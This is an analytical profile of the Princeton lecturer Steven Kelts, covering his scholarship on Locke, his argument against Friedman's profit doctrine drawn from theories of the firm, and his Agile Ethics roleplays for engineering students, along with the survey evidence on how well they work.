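# Steven Kelts: from political theory to teaching responsible computing at Princeton

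## Training in political theory and posts at Princeton

Steven Kelts is a political theorist who leads the teaching of ethics within computer science courses at Princeton University. His earlier research was on the history of political thought, particularly the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, and he took up the ethics of technology only around 2018.

His biographies refer to several interdepartmental institutions at Princeton. The University Center for Human Values (UCHV) is the university's centre for ethics and political philosophy. It hosts the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, an annual series held at select universities. The Harvard historian of political thought Richard Tuck spoke in November 2019 on "Active and Passive Citizens", according to University Center for Human Values' *Deepening Understanding*. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA)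 and the engineering school jointly run the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which studies how digital technologies interact with policy, markets and society. Princeton University's *Center for Information Technology Policy*, the engineering school's page on CITP, lists twenty faculty members, fourteen of them computer scientists. Two of the fourteen, Aleksandra Korolova and Andrés Monroy-Hernández, have used Kelts's exercises in their courses, as Schwarz reported in *Learning to use computing skills, ethically* (2025), an article for the computer science department.

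Kelts is a lecturer. His 2026 computer science department profile, Princeton University's *Steven Kelts*, lists him as "Integrated Ethics in CS Program Lead, Lecturer in SPIA and CS". Integrated Ethics is the name for the exercises, cases and assignments that he fits into technical courses. At American universities, lecturers usually hold teaching posts outside the tenure track, the ladder of ranks that leads to a permanent professorship. Princeton's Politics department lists lecturers separately from professors, alongside postdoctoral researchers and visitors, in Princeton Politics' *Lecturers, Postdocs, Visitors*. That group also includes a "Lecturer with Rank of Professor" and a "Professional Specialist", the second of which is a title Kelts has also held, at CITP. The directory shows only how one department groups its staff, and Kelts's biographies don't give the length or terms of his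 appointment.

### Education and earlier posts

None of the biographies that accompany Kelts's Princeton posts, talks and podcast interviews mentions a degree, a doctoral institution, a dissertation title, any employer before Princeton or the year he arrived there. Short professional biographies often omit these details, and a thesis catalogue may well list his degree, university and dissertation title.

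The length of his teaching career is easier to estimate. The notice for a talk he gave in November 2024, Princeton University's *CITP Seminar*, credits him with two decades of experience "in the classroom and in tech non-profits". Kelts was more exact in a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Ethics for Engineers with Steven Kelts*, where he said he had been teaching ethics for 18 years when he spoke with Ashley Casovan, then at the Responsible AI Institute, about five years earlier. The interview is undated, but Kelts mentions "CEO shootings", probably an allusion to the killing of the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. If so, he spoke with Casovan around 2020 and began teaching around 2002, which roughly fits the two decades in the seminar notice. He would then have taught for about fifteen years before he turned to technology, and the biographies name no institution for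 that period.

### The book on Locke

Kelts's early scholarship is known from a few sentences he wrote in *Steven Kelts*, his undated profile on the website of Zotero, a reference manager. He says there that he specializes in the history of political thought and is working on a book about Locke. Historians of political thought try to work out what past writers meant by their political arguments and what circumstances they were responding to.

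Kelts focuses on commercial circumstances. During Locke's lifetime (1632–1704), English overseas trade was growing and London acquired a central bank, and Locke advised governments on coinage and trade. Kelts argues that Locke responded to these changes in a mix of the philosophical "languages" common in his time. Historians use the word for a shared vocabulary of argument that readers would recognise. Kelts does not list the languages, but natural law, Protestant theology and the pamphlet literature on money and trade are obvious candidates. He also argues that Locke had one constant goal in whatever mode he wrote, "alleviating dependence and inequality". If so, Locke's arguments could share a single purpose even if they do not fit into a single system.

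The second half of the thesis is contentious. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke starts from the premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common. A person makes part of it his own by labouring on it, provided that he leaves enough and as good for others and lets nothing spoil. Gold does not spoil, so money allows people to accumulate far more than they can use, and Locke concludes that by agreeing to use money, they have also agreed to unequal possessions. C. B. Macpherson, in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), read this step as justifying unlimited capitalist accumulation. James Tully, in *A Discourse on Property* (1980), replied that Locke tied property to duties towards other people. Kelts's position appears much closer to Tully's.

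Locke's other writings partly support Kelts's reading and partly complicate it. The *First Treatise* holds that a person in extreme need has a right to a share of another's surplus, and that nobody may exploit such need to make someone a vassal, which is close to a principle against dependence. But in 1697 Locke drafted a plan for reforming poor relief that included forced labour for able-bodied beggars and "working schools" for poor children from the age of three. Locke could have defended the plan as a way to end dependence on the parish, but it would have done little to end dependence on masters and employers. A book that presents Locke as always aiming to relieve dependence would have to settle which kind he meant.

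It is unclear whether Kelts ever published his answer. Web searches turn up no book or article by him on Locke, although a library catalogue could still hold one. His Zotero profile gives his affiliation as Princeton, so the project was still listed there after he joined the university. His biographies from 2022 onwards do not mention Locke. He may have dropped the book, or just stopped mentioning it to audiences interested in technology.

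### Technology ethics and the Princeton Dialogues

According to Schwarz, Kelts began working on technology ethics around 2018, prompted by the example of colleagues who ran the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics. This research collaboration between UCHV and CITP suited a political theorist well, since its stated subject was the interaction of artificial intelligence with "ethics and political theory".

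The organisers wanted to produce reasoning tools to help present and future AI practitioners and policymakers work out the ethical frameworks behind their technical and legislative decisions. They believed that individual engineers' choices could now change the course of whole societies, but that technologists, academics and policymakers had few chances to discuss those choices with one another. They set out to bring these groups together through public conferences, invitation-only workshops and outreach. Some workshops dealt with case studies, and people from universities, industry and government commented on the drafts. The organisers were concerned with uses of AI including medical diagnosis, criminal sentencing, online content moderation and the management of public resources.

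The organisers wrote that critics disagreed about whether individual engineers and owners should take responsibility for the direction of AI or whether central policy should steer it, and they left the question open. Kelts has since focused mostly on the engineers. In the Pondering AI interview, he said ethics review boards and outside experts had a role, but his closing advice to companies was to "empower your engineers to make ethical choices".

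It is hard to judge how much Kelts owed to the project. Schwarz gives it only one sentence, which describes inspiration rather than membership. Neither Schwarz nor the project's own page names the colleagues who ran the Dialogues, and the page lists only the two centres as organisers. The word "colleagues" suggests that Kelts was already at Princeton by about 2018. He later held posts connected with both centres, but the biographies don't link those posts to the Dialogues.

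### Market ideas and the theory of the firm

The description of Kelts's research had changed by the spring of 2022. The biography for *Market Values* (2022), an episode of the ethics and technology podcast Technically Human, describes him as a political theorist and "long-time ethics educator" whose research covered the origins and uses of ideas about markets and included theories of the firm.

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why companies exist and what they aim at. Their existence needs explaining because economists commonly describe markets as coordinating people through prices, with nobody in charge, yet much of economic life goes on inside companies, where managers tell employees what to do. In the classic answer, *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that using a market has costs, because buyers and sellers have to find each other, bargain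 and draw up contracts, and that a firm forms where having a manager direct the work costs less.

A political theorist has reason to care about the answer because managers exercise authority over other people, and a theory of what firms are for shapes opinion about what executives owe to shareholders, workers and customers. The subject plausibly connects to the Locke book, since Kelts had read Locke as a critic of dependence and employees depend on those who direct them. This is an inference, because Kelts does not draw the connection in his short biographies.

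Kelts was also consulting for companies that wanted to align their market value with their ethical values, according to Technically Human, and developing frameworks to help employees "navigate ethical pitfalls". In the episode, he was hopeful about ethics in the technology industry, while the host was more cynical. The producers called him the "optimistic cop". Five months after the episode, he applied the theory of the firm to technology companies in an article, "Rethinking the Firm: Finding the Space for Ethics in Innovation". It appeared in the *Special Issue on Technological Stewardship and Responsible Innovation* (2022) of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, which is published by the main professional association for electrical engineers.

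### Posts since 2022

Kelts's titles changed several times in the following years, and the changes have to be pieced together from biographies written at different times. Besides those already mentioned, the biographies include *Steven Kelts* from All Tech Is Human, a non-profit where he has directed a network of universities; *Steven A. Kelts*, a contributor's page at Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology policy; and *Steven Kelts* from the Keller Center, Princeton's centre for entrepreneurship and design.

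| Date | Source | Post at Princeton, as described |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Technically Human | Lecturer in the Politics department and at UCHV |
| Online by May 2024, same wording in November 2025 | All Tech Is Human | Lecturer in UCHV, affiliate of CITP |
| November 2024 | Princeton University, seminar notice | Lecturer in SPIA, professional specialist for responsible computing curricula in CITP |
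| Undated | Tech Policy Press | Lecturer in SPIA, leader of responsible computing curriculum design in CITP |
| April 2025 | Schwarz | Lecturer affiliated with CITP |
| April 2025, same title in June 2026 | Keller Center | Lecturer in UCHV |
| 2026 | Princeton University, profile heading | Programme lead for Integrated Ethics, lecturer in SPIA and computer science |

"Responsible computing", in two of these titles, means teaching and practice intended to make people who build software consider its effects on others while they build it. The phrase reflects a change in Kelts's job. In 2022 he held posts in parts of the university where political theorists normally work. By November 2024 one of his titles was for designing curricula, and by 2026 he was a lecturer in the computer science department.

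The dates of Kelts's moves are less certain than the table may suggest. He joined SPIA after April 2022 and no later than November 2024. The All Tech Is Human page would narrow that range if it was accurate in May 2024, but its wording stayed the same for a year after Princeton had announced him as a SPIA lecturer, so it may have been out of date from the start. The computer science lectureship is probably his newest post, since it does not appear in the 2024 seminar notice or in Schwarz's April 2025 article, both published on the computer science department's own website. A June 2026 copy of the Politics department's directory of lecturers has no entry for Kelts, which suggests that his post there had ended by then.

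The Keller Center still listed Kelts as a UCHV lecturer in June 2026, more than eighteen months after the seminar notice placed him in SPIA. He could have kept a UCHV appointment alongside the newer ones, but the Keller Center page has none of his later titles either, so it is more likely out of date. The heading of the 2026 profile lists him as a lecturer in SPIA and computer science, but the biography below it lists him as a lecturer in CITP and computer science. Since SPIA is one of CITP's two parent units, the difference may only reflect which name the writer preferred.

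## The 2022 article on technology firms and profit

In "Rethinking the Firm", Kelts uses the history of economic ideas to argue that technology companies have room for ethical judgement when they design their products. He first made the case in an October 2021 talk at an online conference, according to Caron, Cheong and colleagues in *A Mindset, an Ethos, and an Interdisciplinary Undertaking*, the guest editors' introduction to the issue. The talk was part of a track on corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies owe society more than obeying the law and making money. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine lists the longer written version as peer-reviewed.

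Kelts argues against economists who held that a firm should aim only at profit. He approaches them as a historian of political thought, much as he had approached Locke, and asks what problem they were trying to solve. He concludes that they wanted to vindicate free markets, and that their account of the firm left out innovation, the activity technology companies depend on most.

### Friedman and an invented $1 million

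The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of the view Kelts opposes in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). Friedman imagined executives who hold down a price to fight inflation, cut pollution by more than the law or the company's interest requires, or hire the long-term unemployed over better qualified applicants. He argued that each of them is spending someone else's money on a general social interest.

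An invented example shows whose money a chief executive spends when a company cuts pollution more than the law requires. Suppose the company has 10 million shares, sells 500,000 units a year and employs 1,000 people, and the chief executive spends $1 million on the extra cuts. The money can come from three places.

| Source of the $1 million | Who pays | Cost to each (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
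| Lower profits | Shareholders | 10 cents a share |
| Higher prices | Customers | $2 a unit, if sales hold up |
| Lower wages | Employees | $1,000 a year |

The executive could also split the bill, but the total would still be $1 million. Friedman pointed out that all these people could have given their own money to the cause. If the executive spends it differently than they would have, he is "in effect imposing taxes" on them and deciding how to use the proceeds, which is the job of a government. Friedman thought this was wrong as well as unwise, and described people who recommend goals other than profit as preaching "pure and unadulterated socialism".

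Kelts notices that in Friedman's passage, which readers usually take as a defense of shareholders, customers and workers pay too. He asks to whom the executive owes a duty, and answers "all three. And none at the same time."

### A model of prices

This answer makes sense within neoclassical economics, the school that explains wages, profits and the prices of goods by supply and demand. Its central idea is equilibrium, a state in which prices have settled so that supply matches demand and nobody can do better by changing only their own choices. When this holds in all markets at once, economists call it Walrasian equilibrium, after the nineteenth-century French economist Léon Walras.

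In a fully competitive market, the executive in the example cannot raise the $1 million for long. Customers who face a $2 increase buy from a rival, workers who lose $1,000 take another job, and investors who earn less than the going return move their capital. Kelts concludes that the profit rule was less a moral duty than a prediction. A firm in the model must pay and charge market prices or go out of business, so the executive has no real choice about whom to favour.

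According to Kelts, economists had to make several assumptions to get this result. They took input prices and demand for output as known, which left the firm only the task of turning inputs into output efficiently. They also assumed that efforts to improve production would bring constant or shrinking gains. Kenneth Arrow, one of the main architects of equilibrium theory, described the firm as able to improve, but only within such limits. Without them, a firm that kept getting better at production would come to dominate its industry, and monopoly would upset the equilibrium. Kelts argues that the theorists had to assume management and entrepreneurship hardly mattered in order to make free markets look safe. He quotes Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, as saying that the theorists' firm had no "insides".

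Neoclassical economists can answer Kelts with a warning from Harold Demsetz, another theorist of the firm. In 1983 Demsetz cautioned against confusing the firm in the model with real companies, because the model was built to explain how prices coordinate the use of resources. On that view, Kelts is criticising the model for leaving out the inner workings of companies, which it was never meant to explain. But the reply also helps Kelts, because a model that does not describe real companies cannot show that their executives have no choice.

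Kelts's reading accounts less well for the whole of Friedman's essay. Friedman's complaint about taxes concerns legitimacy and does not depend on equilibrium. Nobody elected the executive to decide how much pollution control society should buy, and this objection applies most strongly to a company with money to spare. Friedman also wanted companies to follow the law and ethical custom, so his executive was never free to do whatever was profitable. Even if the profit rule is treated as a prediction, a defender of corporate ethics still has to explain why managers or engineers should make these decisions for other people.

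### Williamson and the repairs to his theory

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, developed Coase's idea about the costs of using a market, which economists call transaction costs, into an account of how firms work internally. He assumed that people have "bounded" rationality: their information and foresight are limited, so they cannot write a contract that covers every future event, and one side may exploit the gaps. The danger is greatest when someone has invested in equipment or skills that are useful only for that deal. A company can avoid some haggling by bringing the work in-house, where a manager settles disputes by giving instructions.

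Kelts objects that managers have bounded rationality too. In Williamson's theory, they monitor employees' effort and use of capital but know only a limited amount about the technology. Kelts sums up the employees' incentives as "all stick and no carrot". Suppose a software engineer sees a much better way to build a product and her manager doesn't understand it. The theory explains how he can make her work harder, but not why she would offer the idea or how it would reach anyone who could use it.

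Kelts goes through later economists' attempts to fill this gap. Some denied that a firm has any power over employees beyond what is in their contracts. In their account, profit is the "residual", the money left over after everyone with a contract has been paid, and it goes to the person who organises the contracts well. Others treated the firm as a bundle of property rights, in which employees have reasons to innovate for the benefit of whoever holds the rights. Neither account fits a large modern company very well, because its shareholders own it and its managers run it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the agent (the manager) may serve his own interests instead of those of the principal (the owner). The standard remedy was to pay managers partly in stock.

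Some of the same economists criticized the remedy. Sharing the residual gives the owner less reason to care about it, and Williamson warned that strong financial incentives could make employees pursue their own targets at the expense of the firm's wider aims. Three other proposals relied less on money. A firm could have a corporate culture, a reputation for sticking to known objectives that gives employees a reason to trust it. It could give employees access to tools and systems with which they develop skills especially valuable to that firm, and so earn higher pay. Or it could offer "implicit contracts", unwritten understandings that it will respect employees' expertise and professional discretion.

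Kelts compares these additions to Ptolemaic epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to keep the earth at the centre. The comparison is a little harsh. Williamson mainly wanted to explain why a company makes some things and buys others, and the later work on culture and discretion comes quite close to what Kelts recommends. His remaining objection is to the motive these theories all give the firm, which respects its employees' judgement because doing so lowers costs or secures their effort. Kelts doubts that norms adopted for that reason are enough to produce innovation.

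### The knowledge-based company

Kelts proposes a different model for the information and communication technology (ICT) company, the "knowledge-based company", which has innovation at its core instead of profit. Such companies share information widely, organise design teams from the bottom up and give stock options to many employees. Kelts argues that Williamson's successors foresaw none of this. He cites Hirotaka Takeuchi and Ikujiro Nonaka, management scholars who studied how companies create knowledge by having people with different skills develop a product together.

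Many of these teams use Agile, a way of developing software in short rounds, often called sprints. The team chooses a small piece of work at the start of a sprint, then shows the result at the end, looks at how people respond and decides what to do next. Kelts sees these revisions as a chance to consider ethics. A team that is already asking whether customers will buy the product can also ask whether it is "for the good of our customers as persons". He is thinking of the product's effects on how people understand themselves and their values, form relationships and see their place in society.

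Suppose a team building a photo-sharing app wants people to spend more time on it each day. After one sprint, it releases an endless feed. Use goes up, but in interviews teenagers report staying awake later than they meant to. The team could change a feature by adding a reminder to take a break, or it could change the objective by replacing the target of more time with one that users would endorse, such as contact with close friends. Kelts's argument depends on teams being able to change the objective. In the summary by Caron and colleagues, companies that aim at "grander, human-affecting objectives" are already doing work that affects ethics, for better or worse.

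### The platform defence and the gun maker

Technology companies have often denied that it is their place to judge this work. Investigators may be able to trace a bridge collapse to an engineer's design, but an information technology can look like a "mere platform" on which users make all the morally relevant choices. Kelts notes that some people defended Instagram this way after its internal research on harm to teenage girls leaked.

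He answers that designers cannot avoid taking a position on how people will use their products. A team that builds a product declares what it thinks of the uses the product implies, especially whether it finds them acceptable. For instance, an endless feed implies long sessions, and the team chose it over a feed that stops. The user still decides when to close the app, but the team has made it easier to keep scrolling than to stop.

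Kelts later gave a simpler version in the Pondering AI interview. He imagined someone who works for a gun manufacturer, has no moral objection to guns and holds users fully responsible for shootings. That person would still fit a safety catch and use good metal, so the gun would not go off by accident or explode in its owner's hand. Similarly, people who feel no responsibility for what teenagers do on social media should not build a platform that would "go off like a bomb in their hands".

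The example works because a duty of care remains even when almost everything else is conceded to the other side. But that duty is narrower than the one in the article. A safety catch protects owners from a gun that does something they did not intend, whereas an app that keeps a teenager awake may be working exactly as its designers intended. A safety catch also doesn't stop a deliberate shooter, although Kelts went on to argue that designers should guard against misuse by hostile users too. Friedman could easily accept the catch, since buyers will pay for a gun that doesn't injure them, but products that harm people and still sell well are harder cases.

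### Whether Agile suits ethical inquiry

Zuber, Gogoll and colleagues, like Kelts, saw promise in Agile. In *Empowered and Embedded* (2021), they argued that engineers shape people's lives through the features they design, so engineers should themselves weigh the values involved during development. They gave five reasons why Agile helps: it is already widespread, its flat hierarchies encourage independent thinking, its teams are a ready-made place for discussion, and it gives those discussions a concrete product to focus on and a clear end point.

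They cautioned that deliberation needs management's support, that regulated industries pose problems of their own, and that the public interest is missing from the Agile Manifesto, the 2001 statement of the method's principles. The manifesto's first principle is to satisfy the customer. In the photo-app example, that would give the team a reason to listen to its users but no particular reason to think about anyone else.

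The issue of the magazine that carried Kelts's article also included a more sceptical one, *Making It Strange* (2022), by Alexandra Morrison and Charles Wallace. Morrison, a philosopher, and Wallace, a computer scientist, drew on their ethics teaching at Michigan Technological University. They accept that Agile and ethical inquiry have a good deal in common. Agile teams hold retrospectives, meetings in which they review their work, hear different points of view and keep the discussion open-ended. Students who have worked this way may also find it easier to accept that an answer is provisional.

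Morrison and Wallace object to what an Agile team must deliver in each round, which is something of value to the customer. Teams usually do this by fulfilling "stories", short descriptions of what a user wants the software to do, and only certain people get to write them. Teams also learn to remove "noise", meaning uncertainty about requirements, technology and people, so that work can proceed in a straight line. Morrison and Wallace argue that an ethical inquiry may need this noise, because a new fact or an overlooked group can change the whole problem.

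In one of their classroom examples, students discussed the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, a technique that adds random errors to published statistics so that nobody can identify individuals. One student first named the government, the American people and researchers as stakeholders. A classmate then raised the effects on minority groups, and by the final round of discussion those groups were central to the student's analysis. The students worked in repeated rounds, as an Agile team does, but had no feature to ship at the end of each. Morrison and Wallace describe such examples as anecdotal, and they don't compare Agile teams with other kinds.

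The two sides disagree most directly about when ethical discussion should end. Zuber, Gogoll and colleagues see a clear end point as an advantage, since a team can't debate for ever. Some of Morrison's students, using a step-by-step method for ethical analysis, felt pushed towards an acceptable answer too soon. A company probably needs both a deadline and time to deliberate, and ordinary Agile supplies mainly the deadline. Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues came close to conceding this in a later paper, *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse*, where they wrote that no existing method built structured ethical deliberation into software development. They designed a form on which Agile teams record the ethical side of their decisions so that outsiders can check it. bidt, a German research institute for digital transformation, reports that the wider project ended by 31 December 2025.

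Besides short rounds and open discussion, Kelts's case therefore requires that teams have the authority to change an objective and that people who are neither customers nor employees have a way to be heard.

### How much room profit leaves

Kelts concedes that "firms cannot last for long without profits", so a company's ethical norms must be cheap and effective. He borrows the political theorist Abraham Singer's point that firms have only a limited "space for norms". Jessica Smith, who studies engineers and corporate responsibility, raised a related worry in the same issue. In Caron and colleagues' summary of her commentary, companies have a conflict of interest when they try to stay profitable while easing public concern about their decisions. Smith did not give up on corporate responsibility, but she wanted outsiders to have more say in those decisions.

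Kelts has described how the space shrinks in practice. In the Pondering AI interview, he imagined an employee who keeps quiet about a troubling product because a grant of stock options is about to become hers to keep. In the article, widespread stock options are one of the features that set ICT companies apart from the older theories, but in this example they are a reason not to speak up, much as Williamson had warned. A manager can also tell a team to leave the matter to an ethics review board, after which the team may stop looking for problems.

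He told the interviewer that ethical work often delays a product slightly and that companies must be willing to accept the delay. He gave the example of Google, which he said held back its Gemini AI model partly over concerns about bias and misuse, and "suffered somewhat" in the way it was released. He hoped most companies would find such delays short and worthwhile, because the product is more reliable and users are happier with it.

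If he is right about that, the spending pays for itself and Friedman would have no objection. Suppose instead that the photo-app team drops its endless feed and the company permanently loses $1 million a year in advertising revenue. That money then has to come from shareholders, customers or employees, as Friedman argued. A company with large profits can afford the loss, so Kelts has good grounds for rejecting the claim that executives never have a choice. But a team can make that choice only if the people above it accept the loss, and Agile gives them no reason to accept it.

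## Agile Ethics: roleplays for future engineers

Agile Ethics is a programme of roleplays in which students act out the development of a product and run into an ethical problem. Kelts traces his interest in this kind of teaching to a conversation with Ashley Casovan, who asked him, "how do you make people ethical?" He answered that he didn't, and that an ethics professor's job is to teach people to argue well, not to change their behaviour.

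He told Pondering AI that the answer bothered him afterwards. He began reading psychology, sociology and business school research on what supports ethical behaviour at work. He concluded that moral reasoning, which he had spent his career teaching, was "the tiniest part of that whole equation".

### The affirmation illusion

Kelts came to distrust agreement in the classroom. Students get into a good university partly by working out what their teachers want to hear. When a professor describes a harmful use of AI, they learn to repeat both the judgment and the reasoning behind it. Kelts calls such students "the original stochastic parrots", borrowing critics' term for language models that string words together without understanding them. This creates the "affirmation illusion", in which the professor sees students agree, though they may think and act as before once they leave.

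He has seen something similar among people who work on responsible technology. A speaker describes what Instagram's recommendations and endless feed do to teenage girls, and everybody nods. Kelts thinks this is a good way to build a community, but it wouldn't have helped a developer foresee the problem. He challenges the people nodding to explain how they would have avoided the problem with only the information the developers had.

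He also suspects that lessons in moral reasoning can backfire, and cites a study of an ethics class at Princeton. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 137 students at the start and end of an introductory moral philosophy course, and 62 students who were not taking it. The students rated practices such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty on a seven-point scale from wrong to right, as well as their confidence in each judgment and how much it rested on intuition or deliberation.

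The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the comparison group's. Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, although the link was weak on average and strongest among those who had started out very intuitive. Relying more on deliberation had no measurable link with changing one's mind, but it was associated with greater confidence.

Kelts told Pondering AI that students who reasoned more were "simply giving more sophisticated arguments" for what they already believed, so it was "at least possible" that teaching reasoning backfires. The study supports only part of this. Oktar and colleagues measured students' confidence but did not collect or grade their arguments. They also found that the course as a whole changed students' minds. They think its arguments and thought experiments probably did this by giving students reasons to doubt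 their intuitions.

The results also do not look much like parroting. The instructor kept his views private and disagreed with some of the shifts, and an initial consensus on meat and luxury spending broke up during the term. The study did not measure behaviour, but Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer did in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). After students discussed the ethics of eating meat, the share of their campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. It did not fall among students who had discussed charity. Kelts's worry is more plausible in a class where the teacher's disapproval is obvious from the start.

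### Four stages and an unpaid hot dog

Kelts accepts the view, common in social psychology, that people make most moral decisions by intuition. Deliberate thinking matters when a situation doesn't fit their habits, and it can also change those habits. Someone who deliberately skips biscuits after dinner may eventually stop wanting them.

He divides a deliberate ethical decision into awareness, judgment, intent and behaviour. His example is a customer who buys a hot dog from a New York street cart and walks off with the $5 still in his pocket.

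| Stage | The customer | What can block the same stage in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Realises that he hasn't paid and that this affects the vendor | One person picks the data and another the training objective, and neither knows enough to see how the two will interact |
| Judgment | Decides that leaving without paying is wrong | A manager asks for a technical fix without explaining why the outcome is bad |
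| Intent | Resolves to go back, unless being late for an appointment matters more | An employee's stock options are about to vest |
| Behaviour | Pushes back through the lunchtime crowd, or gives up | The chief executive overrules the team |

Kelts himself links the divided information to awareness and the stock options to intent. The other two obstacles come from elsewhere in the interview and seem to fit judgment and behaviour.

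The scheme goes back to James Rest, an American psychologist of moral development. Kelts doesn't name him in the interview, but *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar et al., 2025), which Kelts co-wrote, cites a 1986 chapter by Rest and two colleagues for the same four stages. Rest's usual terms were moral sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character, and he allowed each to influence the others. Kelts treats the stages more strictly as a sequence and talks of getting people through them "in the right order".

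An ordinary ethics class mostly teaches judgment. Kelts wanted an exercise that would also let students practice noticing a problem early and acting on it under pressure.

### A roleplay in four sprints

Kelts adapts real cases, some from Google and Meta, and gives each student a role, such as product manager or chief executive, with its own incentives. The choices look technical at first, but then a social harm emerges and the team has to respond quickly. The next sprint usually brings a new consequence of what the team did.

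The Princeton Agile Ethics Program's *Basic Outline of All Role-Plays* includes a full example. TokGen, a fictional start-up, has a model that makes short videos from written prompts. A university hires TokGen to make the campus look more fun and inclusive, and pays per video. Students play TokGen's board, technology journalists or users.

In the first sprint, the university wants to open the tool to 6,000 students, some of whom will enter joke prompts. TokGen can filter the prompts or record users' identities to trace misuse later. The story continues with TokGen opening the tool to everyone and storing identities. By the second sprint, the videos show city streets and designer clothes instead of the campus and its sweatshirts. TokGen can hire cheap human trainers abroad or collect images from students' public Instagram accounts, and the university insists on Instagram.

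The new images make the videos realistic enough for students to create fakes of their classmates. In the third sprint, a student nearly loses a job offer over a fake video that shows them drunk and stealing food, and the university demands the identity data that TokGen has been storing since the first sprint. In the fourth, a newspaper reports that most of the videos show white students and that the videos often sexualise women. TokGen chooses to filter its training data rather than its finished videos. This reduces the number of images of women, and the model stops associating women with university life. The students doing the roleplay then discuss what went wrong in the design process.

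Each sprint has a provisional vote, a discussion and a final vote. A group scores a point if at least one of the other two groups comes round to its position. Board members can also score by persuading others that the most profitable choice is right, and users can also score by persuading others that the company should hand over users' own data.

These rules reproduce commercial pressure quite well, but they reward persuasion, so a student could win by talking classmates into a bad decision. The script also continues the same way after each sprint, however the students vote. That is realistic for a team whose client or chief executive has the last word, but students can't find out whether another choice would have prevented the harm. Kelts described a more responsive version to Pondering AI. In it, a computer system scores each choice, the winner gets applause but no prize, and players can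 look back to see whether their decision in the second sprint caused the later trouble.

### The skin cancer app

Schwarz described a shorter case that Kelts based on a large technology company's product. Students play the chief executive, software developer, general counsel, product manager and user experience designer at a company whose app analyzes a photo of someone's skin and recommends whether to see a doctor. Close to launch, the company discovers that the app is worse at detecting cancer in people over 65 and people with darker skin. The company could launch anyway and perhaps save thousands of lives, delay while it trains the algorithm on more varied images, or scrap the product because it could deepen inequality and falsely reassure some users.

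The best choice depends partly on what people would do without the app. Suppose it catches 90 of every 100 cancers in younger users with light skin and 70 of every 100 in everyone else. If none of these people would otherwise have seen a doctor, launching helps both groups, though unequally. But if most people in the second group would have seen a doctor anyway, some of the 30 whose cancer the app misses may skip the visit because of its result, and launching could leave that group worse off. The team couldn't work out which situation it was in from better accuracy figures alone. The students in Schwarz's account quickly began to disagree.

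### Evidence from a 2023 course

In the abstract for his November 2024 talk, *Agile Ethics* (CITP, 2024), Kelts promised evidence from "a very preliminary study" that used a purpose-built survey, but he gave no numbers. Foster-Hanson and colleagues almost certainly report the same study. Kelts's three co-authors are psychologists, and two of them also worked on the moral philosophy study.

The researchers surveyed undergraduates who had taken a technology ethics course with Agile Ethics roleplays in spring 2023. Of the 132 students enrolled, 67 took part, and they were compared with 315 students who had similar majors and backgrounds. Each participant read about four products, such as facial recognition software, and imagined having to decide how to develop them. Only the last two descriptions mentioned an ethical concern. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

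| Measure | Ethics course | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Moral awareness | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| Reliance on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Reliance on intuition | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Predictability of long-term consequences | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| Weight given to society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| Weight given to the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |
| Likelihood of seeking diverse perspectives | 5.92 | 5.51 |

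All these differences were statistically significant and in the direction Kelts would hope for, but it is much less clear that the course caused them. The researchers had planned to compare students before and after the term, but only 33 from the course completed both surveys, so they used only the second. Students who chose an ethics course, and then chose to answer questions about it, may have been more alert to ethics from the start. When the researchers checked the students for whom they had earlier data, the only significant difference in general traits was that the ethics students were less open-minded.

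The results are weakest on anticipation, the skill the roleplays are supposed to teach. The best test of it is whether students notice an ethical problem that nobody has pointed out. Foster-Hanson and colleagues write that they found no significant difference in moral awareness between the groups for products described without ethical concerns. Their published statistics are a little more favourable, since the size of the gap did not reliably depend on whether the description included ethical concerns. Course students were also more likely to mention terms such as fairness or bias when asked an open question about what developers should consider.

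The affirmation illusion is a problem for the study too. One of the three awareness questions asked students whether they agreed that "there are very important ethical aspects to this situation". Anyone who has just finished an ethics course knows which answer it favours. Participants knew that their instructors wouldn't find out who had taken part, so they had less reason to please a teacher, but they could still have been repeating what they had learned to say.

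Even if the course caused the differences, the roleplays may not be the reason. Students also studied several ethical theories, cases of social harm, whistleblowing and the psychology of moral decisions, and the researchers say they can't tell which parts mattered. The study gives little support to Kelts's remark on Pondering AI that engineers don't need much in the way of "sophisticated ethics lectures", because these students had plenty of them. It is also some evidence against his worry about reasoning, since students who relied more on deliberation showed more moral awareness.

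Kelts told the interviewer that his students had also become more convinced that engineers mean well and can handle moral problems. The paper's main results don't support this. The two groups were about equally confident in their own ability to decide, and the course students were more likely to think that developers put their careers first. He may have had other data in mind.

### Other ethics games

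Researchers elsewhere have reported larger gains from ethics games, but their study designs make the gains hard to interpret. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea into groups of three. Each group spent about an hour with three AI participants and an AI moderator, discussing a lens that records its wearer's memories. The students listed the people the lens would affect, wrote reviews in the voice of one of those people, and then looked for problems and solutions.

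Students' ratings of their awareness of ethical issues rose by 1.43 standard deviations, and ratings of their ability to reason about consequences rose by 1.28. Effects that large are rare in education, but the students rated themselves immediately before and after the session, on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions", and there was no comparison group. The experiment is more persuasive as an answer to the practical problem that roleplays take a lot of staff time. Students said the AI moderator kept the discussion moving, though some found that its strict turn-taking made it hard to explore any idea in depth.

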